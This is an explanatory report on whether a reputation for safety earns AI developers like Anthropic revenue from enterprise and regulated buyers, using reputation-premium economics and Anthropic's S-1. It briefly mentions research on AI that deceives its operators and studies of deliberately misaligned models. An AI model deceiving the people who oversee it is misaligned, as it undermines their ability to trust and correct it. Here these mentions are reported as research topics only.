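# Does a reputation for safety earn AI developers money from business and regulated customers?

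## What is being claimed, and how businesses buy AI models

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text and computer code. A few companies train the most capable ones and charge businesses and governments to use them. Anthropic, one of the largest, says its reputation for safety helps it win and keep those customers, and some investors agree. Sceptics reply that buyers use several suppliers at once and send each job to whichever model does it best or most cheaply. The answer matters beyond Anthropic because competition pushes every developer towards caution if it earns money and away from it if it only costs money.

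In this report, a developer's safety reputation is what buyers believe about how carefully it tests, restricts and oversees its models. Buyers may overestimate or underestimate that care.

### Who sells models, and how businesses pay for them

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. SpaceX sells Grok through its AI unit, which began as xAI and now calls itself SpaceXSI, though news reports also use the name SpaceXAI. Other developers, several of them Chinese, publish the trained parameters of their models. A business can run these "open-weight" models on computers it owns or rents without paying the developer.

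An enterprise customer, meaning a company or public body that pays for AI to use at work, can buy it in four ways. It can pay a fixed subscription fee for each employee who uses a chat assistant or coding tool. It can connect its own software to the developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the software send text to the model and receive answers. It can get the same access through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, from which it probably already rents computing. Or it can buy another company's software that has a model built in.

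According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, reports a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that passed through them in 2025. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computers and compete with it. A bank that adds Claude to an existing Amazon account may be trusting Amazon as much as Anthropic, so sales through cloud marketplaces are weak evidence about the value of Anthropic's own reputation.

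People who buy finished software may never choose a model. Microsoft decides which models run in Copilot, its office assistant. Other tools let users choose. Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that Cursor, a program for writing code, drew developers partly because it seemed neutral between models. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would withdraw its models from the tool, now called Grok Build, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that it has since made a deal to stay. Consultants and software firms also bring models to customers. More than 130 companies joined the early phase of the partner programme that SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXSI, describes in *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

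Outside subscriptions, most buyers pay by the amount of text a model processes, which developers count in tokens, or fragments of words. Customers commit to very little under this consumption-based pricing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that enterprise customers on such terms brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with limited or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending, in return for lower rates. Buyers also have a reason to want firmer terms, since a usage-based bill has no built-in limit. An AI consultant told the news site Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month,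 though this account is secondhand.

Economists call it multi-homing when a customer pays two or more competing suppliers at the same time. Figma, a design-software company, built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, then chose Claude for a new product that turns written instructions into working apps, while keeping OpenAI and Google for other features. How easily a customer can do this depends on its switching cost, which is the money, time and disruption involved in moving work to another supplier. The customer has to rewrite the instructions that steer the model, test the results again and perhaps negotiate a new contract. Most of that switching cost disappears in a tool that already offers several models.

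A regulated customer is an enterprise customer, such as a bank, insurer, hospital or government agency, whose supervisor sets rules on the suppliers it uses. Schools in the United States are in a similar position because a federal law, FERPA, governs student records. Anthropic's contract terms for schools require the customer to confirm that it has the legal authority to designate Anthropic a "School Official", and under FERPA the student data stays under the school's control. These buyers must also be able to justify their choice of supplier to someone else, which is why the argument about safety concentrates on them.

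### Four things that "safety" covers in a sale

Sellers rarely say which kind of safety they mean. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales sheet from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starts with research on AI that deceives its operators and ends by offering businesses "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". In that sheet, safety covers at least four different things, which benefit different people.

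Data security and privacy cover who can read the information a customer sends, how long the developer keeps it, and whether an outsider can trick the model into revealing it. Protecting this information benefits the customer directly, because the customer is responsible for any leak.

A business buyer gains just as directly from reliable, predictable behaviour. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes the test used by Kate Jensen, then Anthropic's head for the Americas: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" But reliability is hard to distinguish from general quality. A model that follows instructions and seldom invents facts is a better product, whatever its developer thinks about risk. If reliability counts as safety, the claim that safety sells means only that buyers prefer products that work, which nobody disputes.

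Preventing misuse mostly protects people other than the buyer. Kahn's 2025 profile describes an Anthropic team that caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies. That work protected potential victims, most of whom may not have been Claude's customers. Buyers do benefit when they put the model in front of the public, since a prankster who gets a shop's assistant to produce hate speech embarrasses the shop. But the restrictions also hurt buyers when a filter blocks honest work. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive gave the example of a user who asks how to make a particular plasmid (a small loop of DNA) and says it is for a virology class, which leaves the model to judge whether the user is really a student.

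The fourth good is precaution against catastrophic harm. Anthropic has pursued this mainly through its responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter security and release rules to the dangers a model could pose. In the same interview, Amodei described one threshold as a model that would let an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that now take something like a doctorate in virology. Precautions against that benefit the public at large. A hospital would suffer from an engineered epidemic whichever supplier it had chosen, and its own purchase hardly changes the odds of one. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Losses on that scale would fall largely on people who have no contract with the developer.

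Anthropic built its reputation on trying to prevent misuse and catastrophe, while customers have most reason to pay for privacy and reliability. Safety work could still help sell models in two ways. First, it may also improve the product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique, and that it also made models more helpful. Second, buyers may reason that a company so careful about bioweapons will be careful with their files. This second link is a guess about how buyers think, and it could fail even if Anthropic remained just as careful.

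### The case for a lasting advantage

Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues, left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Dario Amodei told Kahn in 2025 that they had no idea at first how they would make money, but later found "synergies" between safety research and models that companies wanted. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. In remarks that Fortune (2026) repeated in August, he credited Anthropic's safety-first position with assuring corporate buyers that its models carried less risk than competitors'.

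The strongest version of the argument is that a company that builds a model into its operations takes on the model's failures and cannot inspect the model well enough to rule them out. It must therefore rely on the developer's record. A bank or hospital relies on that record even more, because it must justify its choice to a supervisor. A rival can copy a policy document in a month, but it takes years to build a record of following it. Amodei made this point about track records in the CFR interview and cited two sacrifices Anthropic had made: it held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and it paid for years of research into the inner workings of models (interpretability) while that work had no commercial value. He also argues that selling to businesses gives developers better incentives than advertising, which rewards companies for making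 their products addictive.

Some customer testimony is consistent with this view. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. This is the most useful evidence for the believers' view because the pressure came from regulated industries and reached Anthropic through a third party. However, Johnston may have an interest in promoting such partnerships because he manages them, and "more secure" may refer only to data protection.

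Investors have made parts of this case. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, publishes survey results that place Anthropic first among business buyers, though OpenAI disputes them. Sameer Dholakia of the venture firm Bessemer says enterprise customers do not leave the way consumers do, according to an unsigned interview summary by Stellar Moments. That advantage would come from selling to businesses, so OpenAI would have it too. Delaney and colleagues judge that companies with better safety reputations will "probably" attract more customers, but they have no sales data. They cite surveys of concern about AI among the general public, who do not buy enterprise software.

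Anthropic ties the commercial claim to a larger ambition, which it calls the "race to the top". Amodei was already arguing in 2024, in Time's *Inside Anthropic*, that powerful AI will arrive whether or not cautious developers help to build it, so they should be among the leaders. He argued that a leader can draw rivals into adopting its safety practices by publishing them and showing that they are compatible with commercial success. His main example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and he told the CFR audience that other companies issued their own within months.

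The two claims are in tension because the race to the top works only if rivals copy Anthropic's practices, while a lasting commercial advantage requires something rivals cannot copy. Someone who believes both could argue that buyers will keep trusting the company that adopted the practices first, even after they spread, or that Anthropic will always be one step ahead. Both arguments depend entirely on buyers noticing and remembering the difference between Anthropic and its rivals.

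### The case against

The sceptics' first evidence comes from the same 2025 profile as the believers' quotations. Kahn wrote there that Claude had been winning enterprise customers "largely because it performs better than rivals" at tasks they cared about, above all coding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, ran Copilot only on OpenAI's models until it found Claude better at spreadsheets and presentations and switched to it for those tasks. If owning a stake in a supplier does not stop a buyer from switching, admiring the supplier's caution is unlikely to. Regulated industries seem to buy in much the same way. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) names the insurer AIG and the drug maker Novo Nordisk among the customers and describes such contracts as the result of a procurement "bake-off", a side-by-side trial. The selling point for Novo Nordisk was time saved. Its digitalisation strategy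 director told Kahn that clinical-trial reports used to take 12 to 15 weeks and now take 10 to 15 minutes.

Price also affects which models businesses use. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, said the company's coding assistant would not have worked for users without Claude and would probably have cost too much if it had run on Claude alone. IBM therefore uses several models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" and judged some open models as good as the paid ones. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) warns against relying on any single vendor. A risk manager who heeds that warning will spread work across suppliers, however much she trusts the first one.

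Rivals can also close the gap in safety itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both resemble Anthropic's policy. Dubach doubts that Anthropic deserves the credit, because all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators, but the cause doesn't matter to a buyer comparing the documents. Even SpaceX now advertises safety, although Dubach counts its Grok among the less constrained competitors. Deutscher (2026) covers a September release in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Anthropic's record of keeping its commitments is also imperfect. Dubach cites a Time report that it replaced its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework.

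Dubach concludes that, for a company as large as Anthropic, the safety story limits what it can do and doesn't protect it from competitors. Safety exposes Anthropic to lawsuits, slows some products and reduces the number of customers it can serve, most visibly in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Amodei concedes part of this. On a podcast that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said Anthropic makes commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". A strong brand also has more to lose. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes lists damage to enterprise trust among the possible consequences of an AI failure and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand.

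There is also a simpler rival explanation for Anthropic's success. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributes its lead largely to an early focus on enterprise customers. Any company that hired corporate salespeople and built coding tools before its competitors might have grown much the same way.

### Four predictions and a test of durability

"Safety pays" is too loose to check. It becomes testable once it is broken into the places where extra money could come from. Suppose that T organisations a year hold a tender, a competition in which suppliers bid for a contract. A supplier gains admission to a fraction *a* of them and wins a fraction *w* of those. Each customer uses a quantity *q* a year at a unit price *p*, and a fraction *c* of customers leaves each year (the churn). Once arrivals and departures balance, the supplier has T × *a* × *w* ÷ *c* customers, and its yearly revenue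 is

R = T × a × w × p × q ÷ c

In an invented example, a supplier is admitted to 60% of 1,000 tenders a year, wins 25% of those, loses 10% of its customers each year and earns $100,000 a year from each customer. It would eventually have 1,500 customers and revenue of $150 million a year. A reputation that either raised admission to 75% or cut customer losses to 8% would raise revenue to $187.5 million. A 25% higher price would do the same if customers used as much as before, and it would add more profit because the supplier would need no extra computing.

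The believers' case therefore implies four predictions. The first is that a reputation for safety gets a developer into more tenders. Anthropic's sales sheet quotes Don Permezel of nCino, which sells software to banks, as saying that a provider's trust and security policy was among the first things his company asked about. But questions at that stage may only set a threshold requirement, which a supplier must meet to be considered but isn't rewarded for exceeding. If OpenAI and Google also meet it, Anthropic gains no advantage over them.

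The second prediction is that, among admitted suppliers with similar capability and price, the more trusted one should win more often. Permezel's testimony shows how hard this is to observe, since he goes straight on to praise the model's performance.

The third is a price premium, the extra that a buyer pays for one supplier's product over another's when the two are otherwise equal. Claude was considerably more expensive than rivals' models in late 2025, but that does not establish such a premium. Kahn attributed the higher price to most enterprises' willingness to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks.

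Lower churn, the last of the four, has several possible causes besides trust. A customer may stay because it signed a multi-year contract, or because its compliance department wants to avoid another supplier review. Churn also misses losses when customers multi-home, meaning they use several suppliers at once. A bank that moves nine-tenths of its work to Gemini but keeps a small Claude account has not churned, even though *q* has fallen sharply. Net revenue retention includes this loss because it compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then.

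Any of these gains must also last after a rival releases a better model. Jensen told Kahn that doing what the customer asked should not be much of a differentiator between suppliers, but "right now in AI, it is", which suggests the advantage may be temporary. Rivals often release better models. In the autumn of 2025, new models from OpenAI and Google overtook Claude on some coding benchmarks, and Anthropic retook the lead on most of the leaderboards in late November.

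A longer spell followed in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls poor by the company's standards. He attributes this mainly to a "rough patch" in the relative quality of its models, but also to customers' complaints about data retention and perhaps the summer season. The result could mean that sales follow capability, or that a reputation for safety kept revenue growing even in a bad quarter. Total revenue cannot show which reading is right, because demand for AI was rising everywhere. Testing them would require records of what the same customers spent before and after a rival pulled ahead.

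## When economic theory says a reputation for safety pays

Economists have long studied markets in which buyers cannot check quality before paying and sellers can save money by lowering it. Their usual examples are aspirin, washing machines and car repairs, but a bank that buys access to an AI model is in much the same position. The theory explains when a seller has reason to protect its reputation, and therefore which kinds of safety customers can enforce by switching to another seller.

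### Why a trusted seller has to earn more than its costs

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the hope of repeat business alone can keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that a cheated customer immediately tells every other customer, after which nobody buys a product from that seller unless they can check its quality first.

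This is still not enough if competition has pushed the price of a carefully made product down to what it costs to make. An honest seller then never earns anything above its costs, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Cheating for one period brings a profit, so the seller will cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality they can verify themselves, so the careful product disappears even though people want it.

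A price above cost solves the problem, because the seller would lose future profits if buyers caught it cutting quality. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that high-quality goods must sell above cost, and that the premium repays sellers for what they spent on earning buyers' trust.

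The premium in these papers is a margin over the seller's own costs, not over its rivals' prices. If buyers trust three developers equally, all three can earn that premium while charging similar prices.

### How large the premium must be

Suppose a developer charges a premium of *m* dollars per million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) over the cost of supplying a carefully tested and supervised AI model. Testing and supervising less would save the developer *d* dollars per million tokens, but each year there would be a chance *q* that buyers notice, and the developer would then lose the premium permanently. (Here *q* is the chance of detection, not quantity as in the earlier revenue formula.) The yearly interest rate is *r*, and sales stay level.

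A premium of *m* every year, starting next year, is worth *m* ÷ *r* today. A developer that cuts corners for one year puts that sum at risk with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *q* × *m* ÷ *r*. Its gain is *d*. Staying careful pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × m ÷ r ≥ d

Rearranged, this gives the smallest premium that keeps the developer careful:

m ≥ r × d ÷ q

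A developer that plans to cut corners every year until somebody notices faces the same condition. When buyers always notice within a year, *q* is 1 and the premium is *r* × *d*. That is the basic result in Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working-paper version of the later article, which also works out the case where buyers notice only some of the time.

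With an interest rate of 10% and a saving of $2 per million tokens, a premium of 20 cents is enough if buyers always notice within a year. If the probability that they notice is 20% a year, the premium has to be $1, and if it is 5%, $4.

The required premium also rises when buyers mistakenly blame a careful developer. Suppose buyers leave a careless developer with probability 20% a year, but also leave a careful one with probability 5% because of bad luck or a misleading news story. The required premium then doubles from $1 to $2, because being careful no longer reliably protects the developer's future income.

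Expected growth, by contrast, reduces the premium a seller needs. Klein and Leffler point out that a seller whose sales are growing has more to lose. If sales grow by 5% a year, the $1 premium in the example falls to about 48 cents. If they shrink by 10% a year, it rises to about $2.22. So a developer that expects rivals to overtake it has less reason to protect its reputation than one whose sales are growing fast. Anthropic's growth through 2026 gave it a strong reason to be careful, which would weaken if its sales began to fall.

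### Who already has enough to lose

In Shapiro's analysis, a newcomer must at first sell a good product at the price of a poor one, because buyers don't yet have reason to believe the product is good. The premium it can charge once it has a reputation exactly repays that early loss, so the reputation yields no extra profit over the seller's lifetime. A developer makes extra profit only if it acquired its reputation for less than a newcomer would have to spend. That could be true of a company whose founders would have done the safety research anyway.

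In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers compete for the premium by spending on things like signs, advertising and luxurious shops, whose cost they cannot recover if their reputation is ruined. This spending reassures buyers, even when it does nothing else for them, because a seller who planned to cheat and leave would have no reason to do it. The two sacrifices Amodei cites, delaying the first Claude and funding interpretability research, could reassure customers in the same way.

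Equipment can also give a company something to lose if customers leave. If a machine would be worth little without them, its owner already stands to lose the normal return on it, and Klein and Leffler show that buyers then need to pay a smaller premium or none at all. The leading AI developers have all spent enormous sums on training models, which have little value without customers, and they recover the money by charging more than the models cost to run. A developer with no special reputation for safety may therefore have plenty to lose already, in which case buyers have no reason to pay Anthropic more than its competitors. Developers have less to lose on computer chips, since they can rent them to somebody else.

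A company that sells many products also needs a smaller premium on each if buyers who catch it cheating on one stop buying the others. This favours Google, which sells cloud computing and office software to the same customers, over a company that sells little besides AI.

The premium can survive price-cutting. Allen (1984) shows that when buyers cannot observe quality, they may refuse to buy at a low price because they infer that the seller would now gain more by cheating on quality. This reasoning should matter less to a business that can test a cheap AI model on its own work.

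Shapiro's premium depends on the difference in cost between the quality a seller promises and the lowest quality it can get away with, so an enforced minimum standard shrinks the premium. If a rule cut the possible savings in the example from $2 to 50 cents, the $1 premium would fall to 25 cents. Rules that make a bank question its suppliers more closely may therefore also reduce the premium a supplier earns for its reputation.

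### Failures that buyers cannot see

Economists distinguish between experience qualities, which buyers discover by using a product, and credence qualities, which they cannot fully judge even after using it. Whether an AI model summarises contracts accurately is mostly an experience quality, because the lawyers who read the summaries will find the errors. Whether the developer deleted the contracts afterwards, as it promised, is a credence quality, and so is whether it ran every test it says it ran.

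Shapiro gives safety features as his example of product attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, which means a low *q* in the formula. In the example, the required premium is $20 per million tokens if customers have a 1% chance per year of noticing a shortcut, and $200 if the chance is 0.1%. If *q* is low enough, the premium exceeds what the careful product is worth to the buyer, and nobody supplies it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, adds that reputation works imperfectly in general because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

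A developer's incentive to avoid a shortcut depends on how often buyers notice it, which may have little to do with how much damage it could cause. A developer that drops a test for a failure expected once in fifty years will probably look just as careful as before. Under the formula, developers therefore have the weakest incentive to prevent rare or hidden failures, which include most of the dangers that Anthropic was founded to prevent. They have a much stronger incentive to maintain everyday reliability, but a buyer who can measure reliability directly has less need to rely on reputation.

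Some buyers can judge a product better than others, and their scrutiny can help all buyers. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* argues that a few discerning customers can keep a seller honest if the seller wants their business. A large bank with its own testing team might protect small firms that have none. The small firms would be protected only if the developer sold them the same model under the same terms, and only on the qualities the bank's team can test.

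Outside certification is the usual remedy for credence qualities. An inspector who catches and publishes half of all lapses each year would cut the required premium in the example to 40 cents. But the inspector needs an incentive to inspect thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal under which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. The companies see that choice, and under some conditions they behave safely only if the testing is good.

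Paying regulators only for the unsafe companies they catch works poorly. Once good testing deters bad behaviour, there is little left to catch, so regulators lose the income that was meant to pay for the testing. Bova and colleagues find that it works better to pay regulators every time except when they miss something they should have found. A flat fee also fails if the government cannot tell good testing from bad, because a cheap inspection then earns as much as a thorough one.

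A trustworthy certificate would make safety more valuable in the market, because customers could see which developers are careful and pay for that care with more confidence. But it would also reduce the value of Anthropic's own history, because a newcomer could prove in months what would otherwise take years of good behaviour, and every developer that passed would look equally safe.

### Buying from two suppliers at once

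The premium condition assumes that customers who notice a lapse leave. With switching costs, a business that has built its systems around one AI model may notice a lapse and stay. The formula should then use the chance that customers both notice and leave. If they have a 20% chance of noticing a lapse each year but leave only half the time when they do, that chance is 10%, and the required premium in the example rises from $1 to $2.

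Multi-homing, or using more than one supplier, restores the threat that a buyer will leave. A buyer with a second supplier under contract has already completed the security review and connected the software, so it can move work in days. It may also notice more mistakes, since it can give both models the same task and compare the answers, though this won't show how either developer stores the buyer's files.

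However, the same ease of movement limits what a trusted developer can charge. Suppose switching suppliers would cost a locked-in customer the equivalent of $3 per million tokens. Its supplier could charge $2 more than an equally good rival, and that premium could pay for caution even if the customer cared nothing about safety. A customer that already uses both suppliers can move its work at almost no cost. The premium needed to keep the developer careful then falls to $1, but the customer will pay it only if trust itself is worth about $1 to it.

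*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) sketches a market with several AI developers and finds that, without some switching cost, they undercut one another until none keeps any of the gain from serving customers. The switching cost could come from equipment a customer built for one developer's model, or from rivals having too little spare computing capacity to take on another client. On this account, a computing shortage could keep customers from switching for a while, which would look like loyalty.

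### When the customer has competitors of its own

Most of Tsoy's analysis concerns a single developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give unqualified legal advice to a customer with a cancelled booking. In the game, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then bargains with the developer over the fee, and afterwards decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the businesses choose how much to produce and compete for sales.

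The businesses bear all the direct losses from accidents, whether in reputation or in fines. The developer benefits from safety only because a safer model is worth more to the businesses, so they will agree to a higher fee. More safety data make accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns, and the developer's general-purpose data help a travel agency less than the agency's own data do.

Each business bargains with the developer over how to divide what the AI model adds to that business's profit, taking everyone else's deals as given. By then the developer has already paid the whole cost of its safety work. It may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of the benefit.

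Tsoy's formulas show how large the shortfall can be. If the developer gets half of the gain, customers pay a flat subscription, and the usefulness of the developer's data grows with the square root of its quantity, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit, as long as the businesses do some safety training of their own. Charging by the token, which brings in most of Anthropic's enterprise revenue, makes the shortfall worse because it discourages businesses from using the model. With five businesses whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, the share drops to about 18%.

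The businesses err in the opposite direction, by each spending more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. In the same five-firm example, a business gains about 2.3 times as much from a cut in its own costs as the industry gains in total. However, the businesses in the example still spend less than would be best once their customers' gains from cheaper products are counted.

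These results support part of the believers' case. Businesses will pay for a safer AI model, and competition among them makes them want one more. But they can see how much the developer has invested in safety, so the analysis is about safety itself, and reputation plays no part in it. If the developer can hide a shortcut, Klein and Leffler's problem returns.

Competition between developers also reduces the financial reward for safety. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several developers, safety investment stays the same but fees fall, because each business can threaten to leave. Open-weight models strengthen that threat. Anthropic could therefore remain careful, to its customers' benefit, while its shareholders gained little.

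Promises to cover customers' losses may also earn less than they seem to. Tsoy considers a regulator shifting part of the existing accident costs from businesses to the developer. Investment and profits stay the same, and the fee rises to cover the difference. By the same reasoning, a business whose supplier offers such protection probably pays for it through a higher price.

Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that the businesses are alike and that none of them can use AI to drive the others out of the market.

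### Rules on customers, and rivals that attract less attention

Supervisors of regulated customers set rules for those customers, but often not for the AI developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can backfire. The paper considers a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one field. The two share revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

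In the model's simplest numerical case, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 when there is no rule. A rule that requires 0.49 from the specialist alone lowers the level to 0.49. According to the formulas, if the two companies split revenue evenly, a minimum of 0.38 leads the developer to stop investing in safety altogether, because the law now obliges its customer, the specialist, to do the work. The specialist then does just enough to comply, and the level falls to 0.38.

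Rules on both companies have the opposite effect. With the same even split, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product doubles safety and raises each company's profit by a third. Both companies would have liked to agree to these levels without a regulator, but the specialist would have gained by investing less at the last moment. The rule makes the specialist's promise believable, as the threat of losing customers does in Klein and Leffler's analysis. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

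Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. If Tsoy is right, a bank or hospital under strict rules will pay more for a safer AI model because it saves them compliance work, but if Laufer and colleagues are right, a developer may do better to leave that work to the customer.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) treats a well-known company's reputation mainly as a burden. The paper assumes that users care only about performance, and that an incumbent suffers reputational damage if its AI model behaves too unsafely. A new company faces a looser limit because regulators and the public watch it less closely. Each company decides how much of its training data to label for performance and how much for safety. Where the two aims conflict, the incumbent has to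 give up some performance to stay within its limit.

The newcomer can then catch up with less data. Even an incumbent with unlimited data can lose to a newcomer with a finite amount. Jagadeesan and colleagues also calculate how much data the newcomer needs as the incumbent's data set grows, using a published estimate of how fast language models improve with data. At first, the newcomer's data must grow by the same factor as the incumbent's. In a middle range, the newcomer needs only eight times as much data when the incumbent gets sixteen times as much. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs hardly any more data.

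This result comes from simple statistical models rather than real language models. It also assumes that nobody pays extra for safety above the limit and that safety reduces performance, both of which people who think safety pays would dispute. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as safety and performance conflict less, so it would be small if, as Amodei says, safety research also produces better products. It also shrinks when the newcomer's own limit is nearly as strict as its rival's, as it might be for a company that wants to sell to banks.

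### Harm to people outside the contract

In all of these theories, safety earns money only where failures cost the customer or the developer something. For example, a hypothetical failure might do $1 billion of damage, of which the business using the AI model would bear $10 million. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of that failure by one percentage point would be worth $10 million a year to society but only $100,000 a year to the business, so the developer cannot expect to charge the business more than that for it.

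A customer that receives 1% of the benefit of a safety precaution has no commercial reason to pay for the other 99%, even if it understands the danger perfectly. And when a catastrophe would harm everyone, each customer can leave the others to pay for precautions. Better inspection could help with hidden quality, but it would not solve this problem.

Customers have a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders when a lawsuit, a fine or a supervisor's order makes them pay for it. A bank's supervisor, for example, can make the bank cover a borrower's loss. For those who believe a reputation for safety pays, this is a better reason to focus on regulated customers than the idea that such customers are naturally more cautious. In Tsoy's analysis, higher fines for accidents raise safety spending, though they also lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI. But no fine can take more than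 a business owns, so prices mostly leave out the harm from the largest disasters.

The developers' published research only partly fits this account. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes AI models more helpful to customers. Only one paper was about building deliberately misaligned models to study them, and none were about the dangers of AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentives to stay weak in both areas. However, 19 papers were about interpretability, and customer demand doesn't explain that work at Anthropic, which by Amodei's account had funded it for years without commercial return.

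### What each theory predicts about sales

The theories give different answers on the four ways in which a safety reputation might bring in money.

| Theory | Admission to tenders | Winning against similar rivals | Price | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler; Shapiro | Buyers shut out known cheats | No advantage over equally trusted sellers | Above cost, and higher for more trusted sellers | Low until a lapse comes to light, then very high |
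| Tsoy | Not modelled | Not modelled | Rises with visible safety, falls with competition | Depends on switching costs |
| Laufer and colleagues | Under strict rules, customers reject a developer below a cut-off | Not modelled | Companies agree on revenue shares before investing | Not modelled |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Breaking the safety limit does damage; exceeding it earns nothing | A less-watched rival can win with less data | Not modelled | Users follow performance |

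The theories lean towards treating safety as a minimum that a seller must meet to be considered. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers choose at random among sellers with clean records, so a good reputation makes a seller eligible but gives it no advantage over the others. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, a strict rule can lead the specialist to reject a developer that has done too little on safety, and a developer facing that risk may do only the minimum needed to keep the specialist. Under either result, a reputation for safety helps Anthropic against OpenAI or Google only if buyers think those companies fall short of the minimum.

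The theories disagree most about what happens when a less trusted rival releases a better AI model. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' theory, users switch to the better model. In Shapiro's, buyers differ in how much they value quality, so those who care most about the qualities they cannot check would stay with the trusted developer and keep paying more. If those who believe a reputation for safety pays are right, regulated customers should move less of their spending than other customers do when a rival releases a better model. They should also react more sharply to a lapse by the trusted developer, even if its AI model is still the best available.

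## What developers tell investors and what buyers tell surveys

Anthropic has told investors that its emphasis on safety may attract business customers, and investment firms, consultants and journalists have surveyed business customers about how they choose and use AI. Neither kind of evidence is a record of purchases. Sellers write with lawyers and share prices in mind, and buyers may describe their motives too favorably. The surveys are still useful because only buyers know whether trust, quality or price decided a sale.

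### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic says that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, but that a perceived lapse could hurt it disproportionately.

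The warning about a lapse is a risk factor, one of the disclosures US rules require about the main things that could make a company's shares a bad investment. Shareholders can sue if the registration statement leaves out something important. Naming a risk has little downside and may protect the company in court, so its lawyers have reason to include anything that could plausibly happen. They don't have to estimate how likely it is or how much money it would cost. Nolan reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover threats to its business. The SEC does not vouch for any of this, and according to a notice on the cover, no regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy.

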